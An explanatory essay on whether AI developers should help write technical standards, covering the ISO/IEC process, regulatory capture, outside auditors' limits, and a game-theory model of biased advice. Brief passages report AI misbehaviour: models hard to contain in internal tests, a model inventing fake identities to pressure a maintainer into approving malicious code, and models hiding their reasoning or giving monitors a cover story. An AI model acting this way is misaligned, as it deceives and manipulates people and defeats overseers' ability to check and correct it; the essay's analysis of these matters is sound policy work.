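# What expertise is lost when AI developers are excluded from standard-setting

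## How standards are made and what it means to exclude a developer

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as shaping a plug or testing a brake. Experts write it inside a standards body, usually a private organisation, and anyone may then follow it. Several of these bodies are now writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people who know most about how AI systems behave work for AI developers, the companies that train AI models or build AI systems. These companies will have to meet the standards' requirements, so they may write them to suit themselves if they take part, but without them the remaining authors may lack facts they need.

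In *Taking Standards Seriously*, the legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) distinguish technical standards, which cover matters like interfaces and test procedures, from management standards, which cover how an organisation runs itself. A technical standard for AI might specify how to measure a system's errors, while a management standard might only require the company to have some process for measuring them. Requiring a process takes far less inside knowledge than specifying a measurement, so a committee short of expertise has a reason to settle for the process.

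### From proposal to published text

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, publish a common rulebook for their committees that illustrates how standards are made. Under ISO/IEC (2026), a national body or another eligible sponsor proposes a standard and should make every effort to attach a first working draft. The national bodies that take part in the committee then normally have twelve weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts. The committee can ask for a waiver if very few countries have the necessary industry or technical knowledge, which could easily be true of the most capable AI models.

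A working group drafts the standard. National bodies appoint its experts, who act "in a personal capacity" and do not speak for the body that appointed them. An engineer from a large AI company therefore participates as an individual, though the company still pays their salary. Only registered experts may take part, except that the convenor can invite a guest with relevant expertise to at most two meetings.

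Once the group agrees on a draft, the committee's national bodies have eight to sixteen weeks to comment on it. The committee must respond to every comment. Its chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Unanimity is not required, so an objector cannot veto the draft but does have a right to be heard.

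The wider public can usually comment at the next stage, the enquiry, when every national body receives the draft for a twelve-week vote. ISO says its members show the draft to as many stakeholders in their countries as they can, and base their national vote on the comments they collect. The AI Standards Hub notes that some other standards bodies invite comments only from members or a selected group.

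A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments do not count. The rule on comments makes expertise important, because a national body that dislikes a draft but cannot say what is technically wrong with it has no usable vote against it. If the committee has made technical changes since the enquiry, a final six-week ballot follows, during which nobody may make further technical changes. ISO or IEC then publishes the standard, and the committee reviews it at intervals and may revise or withdraw it.

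The process is slow compared with AI development. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final ballot after 36 months, though they can grant one extension of up to a year. They don't count time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same test to see whether they get the same result.

### How a voluntary document gains legal force

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* defines a standard as something with which "compliance is not compulsory". The EU often legislates a general duty and leaves the detail to standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) gives an example from the draft of the EU's AI Act, which requires a biometric identification system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". That gives an engineer almost no guidance. The European Commission can ask a European standards organisation to write a more detailed standard,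 which EU law calls a harmonised standard. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume the company complies with the law the standard covers. EUbusiness, a news service, even describes accepted harmonised standards as part of EU law. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show compliance without the presumption. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act, and its membership is in dispute.

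Standards can gain legal force in other ways. The EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026) points out that EU law can make a standard mandatory by referring to it directly. Mueller and Yoo note that in the United States, a company accused of negligence may offer its adherence to a widely accepted standard as evidence that it acted reasonably, though a court need not treat that as decisive.

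In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation to replace the one from 2012, but Parliament and the Council have yet to consider it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the change. The headline aim is to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission also wants to clarify when it may use "common specifications", a back-up for cases where no full standard is ready. These matter for exclusion because the Commission can develop them itself, without waiting for a committee on which companies sit. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, wants the Commission to retain final responsibility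 for ensuring that harmonised standards comply with EU law (*ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, CEN-CENELEC).

### Capture

The more legal weight a standard carries, the more a company gains by shaping it. Capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence causes a rule or its enforcement to serve the industry at the public's expense. Mueller and Yoo trace the theory to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who did not use the word "capture".

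An industry may support a rule because the rule is good, so its support does not prove capture. A captured rule can also be strict. Mueller and Yoo describe how a large firm may favour a costly requirement because its smaller rivals will struggle to meet it. And a company can capture a rule without a seat on the committee that writes it. Mueller and Yoo cite a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes its own rules, that found industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the agency as public-interest groups did. Removing a company from a drafting committee closes one channel of influence and may leave the others open.

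### Five roles and one clause

A developer can draft a standard, vote on it, comment on it, supply evidence for it, or lend staff to the people who write it. Exclusion means denying the developer one or more of these roles. Anyone who proposes to "keep industry out" ought to say which, because the costs differ a great deal. Take an imagined clause for software that decides whether two photographs show the same person:

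> Before release, the developer shall test the system on 10,000 pairs of photographs. The system shall give a wrong answer on no more than 1 per cent of them.

This is nearly useless, though it looks sensible. Suppose that 9,900 of the pairs show two different people and 100 show the same person twice. A program that always answers "different people", without analysing the photographs, would pass, because it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000, which is exactly 1 per cent.

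An engineer who had built such a system and sat in the working group as a *drafter* would probably catch this at the first meeting. The software can wrongly match two strangers or fail to match two pictures of one person. Changing how similar two faces must be before the software declares a match makes one error rarer and the other more common, so the clause needs a limit on each. Any competent statistician could have pointed this out, but would not know how the two error rates behave on the cameras that customers actually install. However, the engineer would also be helping to choose the limits. If the employer's product wrongly matches strangers once in a thousand tries and its nearest rival's does so once in five hundred, the engineer has an obvious reason to favor a limit between the two, which the rival's product would fail.

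A developer who can only *comment* can make the same objection in writing once the draft circulates. It might add that 100 pairs of the same person are too few, because a system that misses 5 per cent of true matches could easily miss two in one run of the test and eight in the next. Under rules like those of ISO/IEC, the committee must reply, though it need not agree. The committee therefore still receives much of the developer's knowledge, but only after others have settled on the general approach. It is easier to correct a clause through a comment than to persuade the committee to use a different kind of test.

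Losing the *vote* removes the least knowledge, because the company could already have put whatever it knows about the 1 per cent limit in a comment, and nobody can alter the test by the final ballot. A vote adds the power to refuse the standard, but often the company has no vote anyway. In ISO and IEC the national bodies vote, and under a 2022 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, only representatives of national bodies can adopt standards that the Commission requests. A company's engineer can thus write a text on which the company has no formal vote, although the company may well have advised its national body how to vote.

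As a supplier of *evidence*, the developer gives the committee error rates from systems in service, broken down by lighting, camera and age of the photograph. Without these, the committee would have to guess whether an error rate of 1 per cent is trivially easy to achieve or out of reach. The company may have picked its best results, so it would help if independent laboratories repeated the test.

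*Lending staff* suits tacit knowledge, which people have from experience but cannot fully write down. An employee on secondment, a temporary posting, might spend six months at the standards body helping to build the test. The employee has a right to return to the company afterwards and expects to do so. They may know which pairs of photographs look easy but still fool the software, or why two laboratories running the same test get different results.

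A developer can therefore lose the right to draft a standard and vote on it, and still give its writers most of what they need. A company with a vote and three engineers in the working group may also withhold its error figures, in which case including it adds very little.

### The two positions

The argument for keeping developers out of drafting does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The limit on wrong matches affects how many strangers get through a door and how many rightful users are kept out, and no measurement can settle what that balance should be. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a "democratic deficit" when governments rely on industry for technical standards, because people whom citizens cannot hold to account then choose between competing values. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, concede that less technical participants may struggle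 to see how a design choice serves the industry. Large companies employ specialists who work only on standards, while a charity may be unable to spare anyone for the meetings. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that standards bodies typically rely on employees of large technology companies, and saw a risk that decisions would favour those companies when their interests conflict with the public's. A company that helps to set the limit and choose the photographs, and can keep attending meetings longer than anyone else, is likely to end up with a rule that its product already meets.

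The case for including developers is that standards written in ignorance can fail the public just as badly. Mueller and Yoo argue that people who build and deploy AI systems have seen first-hand how those systems fail and which remedies work outside the laboratory. Governments cannot easily hire people with that knowledge when pay for a new AI PhD can reach $800,000 a year, and a handful of generalists would not be enough, since expertise in one use of AI often does not carry over to another. Hadfield and Clark call the resulting shortfall a "technical deficit". Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer, which is a conflict of interest but does not make the argument wrong. People who have never built a face-matching system may write a clause that a useless program can pass. Or they may write one that no product can legitimately meet, and then companies withdraw their products or learn to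 game the test.

Mueller and Yoo also doubt that industry would dominate as completely as critics fear, because chip makers, cloud companies and model developers want different things and can check one another. This seems right where their interests diverge, as they might over which hardware a test assumes. The argument is weaker for a lenient error limit, which most of them would welcome.

Both positions can be true, because one is about who should decide and the other is about who has the knowledge. They conflict only where the knowledge cannot be obtained unless developers share in the decision. How often that happens depends on what developers know that others cannot find out, and on how far a company's interest distorts what it tells them. Five existing arrangements, ordered from most developer control to least, show how this works in practice. Telecom firms write their own standards.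 Developers sit beside other experts on the EU's AI standards committee. Independent experts draft the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and developers comment on it. A medicines regulator makes the company hand over its data and then decides for itself. Tobacco companies are kept out of setting the rules on their own product. Two tools might recover some of what exclusion loses. One is structured disclosure, a duty or agreement to hand over specified information in a form that someone can check. The other is the movement of staff through secondment and hiring.

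## What AI developers know that others do not

AI developers' advantage over other potential writers of a standard depends on the kind of knowledge. Some knowledge is in company files, and nobody else could reconstruct it. Some is skill that outsiders already have or could acquire in a few weeks. Other people know more than developers about some questions a standard has to settle, such as how many benefit claimants a fraud detector may wrongly accuse.

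### Seven kinds of knowledge

A developer knows what data its model was trained on. That data may include dual-use material, such as papers on viruses that would help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company could tell an outside tester: which topics it excluded, what share of the data is dual-use, and how much dual-use material its filters missed. Other firms may hold some of this information, because data providers, model developers and firms that adapt finished models increasingly share the work of building AI, as Yoo (2026) describes in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*. Nobody can work out all of it from the model's answers. A committee without this information might require developers to remove all dangerous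 biology from their data without knowing whether a filter can do that or how much ordinary medical material it would also remove.

Developers also run tests that they don't publish. Anyone with enough money can repeat a published test on a released model, but not a test they have never heard of. Unpublished failures matter most, since a committee could spend two years agreeing on a method that several companies have already tried and dropped. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once assured METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Getting more than an assurance takes a lot of staff time. In 2026 METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic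 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The public still did not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The knowledge gap between AI developers and others is widest for unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, but some results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. A few outsiders see such models early,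 but everyone else has to wait, even if they are willing to pay. The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which developers give the government pre-release access for national security tests.

They may wait indefinitely. Mills found people at both companies debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A committee that knows only the public models might set a limit that an existing model already exceeds. It might also write duties that apply only when a model is released, which would not cover models that a company uses only in-house. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

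Outsiders learn about some incidents because a victim complains or because an outsider was running the system at the time. For example, Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. But a near miss leaves no victim to complain, so if a monitoring program stops a break-in at the last moment, the developer may be the only one who knows that it happened and which safeguards had already failed. A committee that compiles its list of hazards from the news will leave these cases out.

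Developers can also see how very large numbers of people use their systems. A business that deploys a model sees only its own customers, and researchers who run surveys or ask volunteers for their chat logs see only some of this use. Real use can look very different from a test. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. That same week, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presented measurements of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, in the company's own research. The agents finished 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that take people two to four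 hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these prove public benchmarks mislead. Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, since researchers may give agents tasks that nobody could finish, or explain them badly. But a committee could not have discovered the discrepancy without the companies' data, and the size of the gap would matter a great deal to anyone writing a rule about how closely people must supervise an agent.

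Developers learn how a safeguard affects a service by running it. If a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, a service with 100 million harmless requests a day would turn away 100,000 of them. University researchers can test the same kind of filter on a model they have downloaded and count how many attacks it stops, but they can't easily find out how it handles a real day's traffic or how many customers it drives away. Without those figures, a standards committee may demand an impractical safeguard, or believe a company that wrongly claims a safeguard is impractical.

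The last kind is elicitation, the skill of drawing out everything a model can do. A model that fails a task at first may succeed if the tester rewords the request, supplies better tools or trains it on similar examples. Charnock and colleagues point out that the software around a model can significantly change its performance even when the model itself stays the same. Much of this knowledge is tacit, but independent evaluators also have it because they do the same work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends government safety institutes as contributors partly because they have their own technical experts. Outsiders can relearn the skill on each new model if they have access and a few weeks of skilled labour. They can't yet hand the whole job to AI. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results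 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A committee without this skill is likely to specify a test that a dangerous model passes because the tester gave up too early.

### What outside testers miss

Outside testers often have only black-box access: they can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes the reasoning it writes out along the way. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and usually some ability to train the model further. White-box access lets a tester examine and alter the model's internal calculations.

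*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for deeper access. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. There are too many possible inputs to search by asking the model questions.

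A tester can miss rare behaviour even after finding the right question. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to one prompt once in 500 attempts. A tester who tries the prompt 100 times has about an 82 per cent chance (0.998 to the power of 100) of never seeing that answer. If the public then tries it a million times, the answer will appear about 2,000 times. A tester with grey-box access could have calculated the probability of that answer from the model's output probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it.

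Deeper access also makes different tests possible. Safety training can suppress an ability without removing it, and someone who sees only refusals can't tell whether the ability is still there. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 work by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues as evidence that tampering with a model's internals can reveal dangerous abilities that questioning misses entirely. Black-box testers used to partly make up for this by reading the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less dependable. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them.

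External testers can also lack time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the external testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one or rerun one that went wrong, so they find little beyond the obvious problems.

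Some researchers are less dismissive of black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum that any informative audit needs, and says that it is easy to repeat, works whatever the model's design, and shows how the system actually behaves. That makes it a good basis for a standard about whether a product works, such as the face-matching clause, which needs nothing more, but not for certifying that a dangerous ability is absent.

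Developers have a legitimate reason to hesitate before granting more access, since a tester can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and design. A committee also cannot yet determine from the evidence how much access to demand. Charnock and colleagues classify types of access and review other people's findings, but they don't measure how many more dangers a tester would catch with, for example, two more weeks or a view of the model's internals.

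### How quickly the knowledge ages

Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizon, measured on mostly software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Over the twelve weeks of an ISO enquiry vote, it would grow by about 70 per cent. Over the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow for a project to reach its final ballot, it would grow about a thousandfold, if the trend lasted that long.

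Even specialists can underestimate AI progress. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that forecasts less than two months old already felt "much too conservative".

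The individual estimates are uncertain. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for that twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the best models were completing most of the tasks it had. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that systematic errors in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A committee can therefore rely more on the growth rate than on any particular time horizon.

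Rapid growth in AI time horizons should be interpreted carefully. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a thousandfold increase in time horizon does not imply that a model is a thousand times as capable.

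Some knowledge lasts much longer than the rest. A limit on a test score may be pointless within months, and so may the trick that gets the best performance out of a particular model. The observation that refusals can hide an ability will probably hold for years. A committee could put the durable requirements in the standard itself and the numbers in an annex that is updated often. It would need a steady supply of facts to keep the annex current, so a single good briefing from a developer or former employee would not be enough. Outside evaluators can't always keep up. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's limited capacity may delay its measurements of new models or cause it to skip some.

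### What others know as well or better

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. This gives researchers white-box access without having to ask permission. They can remove the safeguards, train the model further and publish what they learn. Charnock and colleagues drew on this research for their list of advanced test methods. The results apply only partly to closed models, particularly if those are more capable. Evaluators also publish data, which allowed Fithian and ErnestScribbler to check METR's calculations. Former employees know a good deal about how the companies work and can share what their confidentiality agreements allow. Governments can also hire AI staff of their own.

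Frontier developers know much less about how an AI system will affect a clinic, a court or a job applicant. The EU's AI Act lists employment, education, public benefits, law enforcement and border control among its high-risk uses. A frontier developer may supply the model inside a system for one of these uses, but often a different firm builds the system, and many of these systems contain no general-purpose model. The maker of a hiring tool is also an AI developer, and it knows things about its product that a committee would want to know and would not learn from OpenAI.

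Much of the knowledge needed to set a standard can lie outside the technology, as a Dutch case shows. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for possible fraud, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those with immigrant backgrounds. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* attributes the scale of the harm partly to the lack of any published standard for an acceptable error rate or adequate human review. An engineer could have measured the error rate. But to decide what rate was acceptable, a committee would also have needed to know what an accusation does to a family and whether officials examine a flagged file or just approve it. Caseworkers, lawyers and the families could have explained that.

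In 1978, US federal agencies issued guidelines for paper-and-pencil employment tests. They covered how to compare pass rates between groups, what difference counts as a problem, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. All three questions still apply to AI hiring tools, but the guidelines fit those tools badly and nobody has written a replacement. Whoever updates them has to understand both how the tools work and what the law is meant to prevent. According to Just Security, few people know both fields well.

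Just Security also says that until a standard explains a general legal requirement, companies have to decide for themselves what compliance involves. Their internal documents become the working definition, and courts may then refer to those documents because nothing better is available. So a committee that excludes developers and fails to finish its standard may leave them with more control than they would have had as members.

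### A clause requiring a dangerous-capability test

Suppose that a committee wants to stop companies from releasing models that would make serious cyberattacks easy, and writes this imagined clause:

> Before release, an independent tester shall give the model 50 hacking exercises. The developer shall not release a model that completes more than 20 of them.

A model that refuses all hacking requests will pass a test for dangerous hacking ability because it completes none of the exercises. If somebody finds a jailbreak a week after release, anyone can use the ability the test was supposed to detect. An experienced evaluator would notice this problem as quickly as a developer's engineer, but other facts are harder for outsiders to obtain.

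| What the committee needs to know | Who knows it | Substitute if developers stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Which hacking skills would do the most damage | Security agencies, security firms, past victims | None needed |
| How to stop refusals from hiding an ability | Developers, evaluators, researchers who use open-weight models | Evaluators' advice: test a version without safety training |
| How long a fair test takes, and with what tools | Evaluators; developers for their newest models | Evaluators' experience; the EU code's 20 business days |
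| Whether the model met the exercises in its training data | The developer, and perhaps its data suppliers | New exercises that nobody has published |
| How the best unreleased models score | The developer; sometimes government testers | A guess from the scores of public models |
| How well safeguards work in service, and what they cost | The developer | Trials on open-weight models, without real traffic |

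With the substitutes in the first four rows, a committee without developers could do much better:

> Before using a model outside its test environment, whether or not it plans a release, the developer shall give an independent tester at least 20 business days with a version that has no safety training. The tester shall set 50 unpublished hacking exercises and give the model the tools its users will have.

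This closes the loophole for refusals and covers models that stay inside the company. It depends on the developer's cooperation during the test, but not on its help with the drafting.

The limit of 20 is still a guess. Suppose the best public model completes 15 exercises and the committee allows a little room for progress. If a company already has an unreleased model that completes 48, the limit will forbid its use. That may be the right outcome, but the committee would not know how large a decision it was making, or whether a safeguard could make the model acceptable. The exercises would also soon stop being informative, because a successor could score at most 50, barely above the current model, even if it were far more dangerous.

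A developer could report the score of 48 without drafting or voting on anything, and a government tester with early access might be able to confirm it. Confirmation is useful because outsiders who see a company's private figures sometimes interpret them differently from the company. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without a second source, the committee has to rely on a number from a company that wants to use the model and would prefer a higher limit.

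## How a developer's interest distorts its advice, and when the advice is still worth having

A company that would prefer a higher limit may still report its model's score honestly, but the committee cannot tell whether it has. Scholars of regulatory capture have looked for the effects of such interests in real rules. Game theorists have calculated how much a listener can learn from an adviser who wants a different decision than the listener does.

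### What counts as capture

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want the state to give it money, keep out new rivals, restrict substitute products, or help fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer keeping out rivals over receiving money, because new entrants would take a share of any subsidy. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

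Stigler's most detailed evidence concerns truck weight limits, which look purely technical. By the early 1930s every US state had them, and railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Limits tended to be stricter in states where the average rail journey was short, which is where trucks competed hardest, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. Texas and Louisiana blatantly protected the railways, allowing a truck that served only one railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, to carry only 7,000.

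Limits were also looser where more of the roads had a good surface, as they would have been if officials cared only about protecting the roads. So the regression contains evidence of public spirit as well as private influence. For six-wheel trucks, the link with road quality is weak enough to be chance, although Stigler calls all three links significant. A reassessment fifty years later in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, called the article's most famous line an overclaim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, in which a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms, as a requirement for costly drug trials does.

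Carpenter and Moss (2013), a political scientist and a historian, ask for stronger proof of capture. Carpenter explained in ProMarket that, under their definition, regulation is captured only if it consistently favours the industry, and that capture can be weak or strong. Because people disagree about the public interest, he suggests judging regulation against the purpose of the statute. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes their complaint that most people who allege capture never try to establish what caused the rule.

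Someone who thought a company had captured the face-matching clause would therefore have to show what limit the public interest required, that the committee chose a laxer one, and that it did so because of the company's pressure. The first step is hard because the AI Act's wording on accuracy is too vague to determine that limit. If only the companies know how accurate a system can be, capture is easier, and it is also harder to prove because nobody else can say what a well-informed committee would have chosen.

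### Burying a regulator in information

A company can distort a decision without saying anything false. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how a party can gain control of a rule by making the argument too expensive for others to follow. US agencies must consider every submission on a proposed rule, and the law does not require submissions to be short. Memos, meetings, technical comments and petitions pile up until groups with little money stop following them. The agency then hears mainly from those who can afford to continue. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and the dominant party is not trying to manipulate anyone. ISO committees are vulnerable to this too, because they must also respond to every comment.

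*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

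This finding does not resolve Wagner's complaint about volume, because Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length and had already removed attached reports, which may have accounted for much of the volume. But their result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to obtain developers' knowledge through comments. A developer could put its error rates in a comment, but business comments relied more on websites, assertion and the company's standing. Even a useful comment may not change a rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 US federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

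### What people in AI policy have seen

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts were mostly American, and none then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can exert influence and asked which mattered most.

Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. A company can do this by publishing a voluntary safety policy that then becomes the starting point for legislation. Experts named advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, in 13 interviews. They named academic capture, in which companies influence researchers with money or computing power, in 10, and information management, in which companies withhold awkward facts and publicise convenient ones, in 9. Only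 one expert mentioned the overload that Wagner describes. One expert also suspected companies of deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies, and critics have reported other tactics inside JTC 21.

A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than officials and can produce more statistics. The staffer also recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government cybercrime specialists. They gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited their employer, and a committee that excluded them would have lost both.

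In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, sponsoring research and setting standards in closed consortia, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common kinds were trying to shape public debate and breaking or stretching existing laws. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Some companies also argued that lawmakers don't understand the technology, which is sometimes true and is also the usual argument for including developers in standard-setting.

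Neither study can show how much influence companies have. The figure of 15 out of 17 counts opinions about importance, from a non-random sample of people who had just read a list of possible answers. The news counts depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles taken from a collection that the researchers and their colleagues had put together, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 found through a systematic search of Reuters reports. The two people who independently labelled each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35, though they later discussed every disagreement. Breaking a law is also not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, since the law may be just what the public needed.

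Quiet influence rarely makes the news, so Reuters is unlikely to report that a committee softened a clause at a company's suggestion. Neither study compared a rule with what officials would have written without the company. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their results do not establish causes. Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues did not think companies had already captured US AI policy.

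### A model of biased advice

A committee deciding whether to admit a developer needs to compare the damage from the developer's bias with the damage from the committee's own ignorance. A simple model shows how the two trade off.

Suppose the committee must choose how strict a rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right point on the scale depends on the facts, and the committee considers every point equally likely. The developer knows the facts but wants a rule laxer than the right one by an amount *b*, its bias. (A firm that wanted to burden smaller rivals would prefer a stricter rule, but the math would be the same.) The committee's loss is the square of the distance between its rule and the right one, so one miss of 0.4 is as bad as four misses of 0.2.

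If the committee ignores the developer, it should choose 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12. If it lets the developer decide, every rule is too lax by *b* and the loss is *b*². Letting the developer decide is therefore better than ignoring it whenever *b* is below 0.29, the square root of 1/12.

The committee could also keep the decision and ask the developer for advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes advice from someone who can say anything to a listener who can check none of it. If the developer named an exact number, the committee would add *b* to correct for the bias. The developer would foresee this and name a lower number, so the committee would have to add more, and so on. The committee therefore cannot rely on any exact figure, but the developer can credibly tell it which of a few broad bands contains the right answer.

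When *b* is 0.05, there are three bands of strictness: 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, and 0.87 to 1. The committee adopts the midpoint of the band the developer names, which is 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. Suppose the right strictness is 0.60, so the developer would like 0.55. If it named the lowest band, it would get 0.27, which is laxer than it wants. It does better by truthfully naming the middle band, because 0.70 is closer to 0.55.

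The bands are narrower at the strict end. A developer that asks for a strict rule is arguing against its own interest, so the committee can take it almost at its word. A request for leniency could mean many things. When *b* is 0.2, two bands remain, 0 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, so the committee learns only whether the rule should be extremely strict. Once *b* reaches 0.25, there is only one band, and the advice is worthless.

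With *N* bands, the committee's average loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The first term is the loss from *N* equally wide bands, and the second is the extra loss because the bands are unequal. This is the best that advice can do. The developer could also talk nonsense and the committee ignore it, and neither would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

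| Developer's bias *b* | Committee ignores developer | Committee hears unverifiable advice | Developer decides | Developer decides above a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.12 | 0.065 |

Listening to the developer is worse for the committee than obeying it, even though a committee that listens could always do as the developer asks. Once the committee knew what the developer wanted, it would correct for the bias. The developer expects this and gives vaguer advice, and the committee loses more from the vagueness than it gains from the correction. This always happens here because, if advice has any value, *N* is at least 2, and the second term of the formula alone is then at least *b*². With a single biased adviser whose statements nobody can check, the committee should either hand over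 the decision or ignore the adviser.

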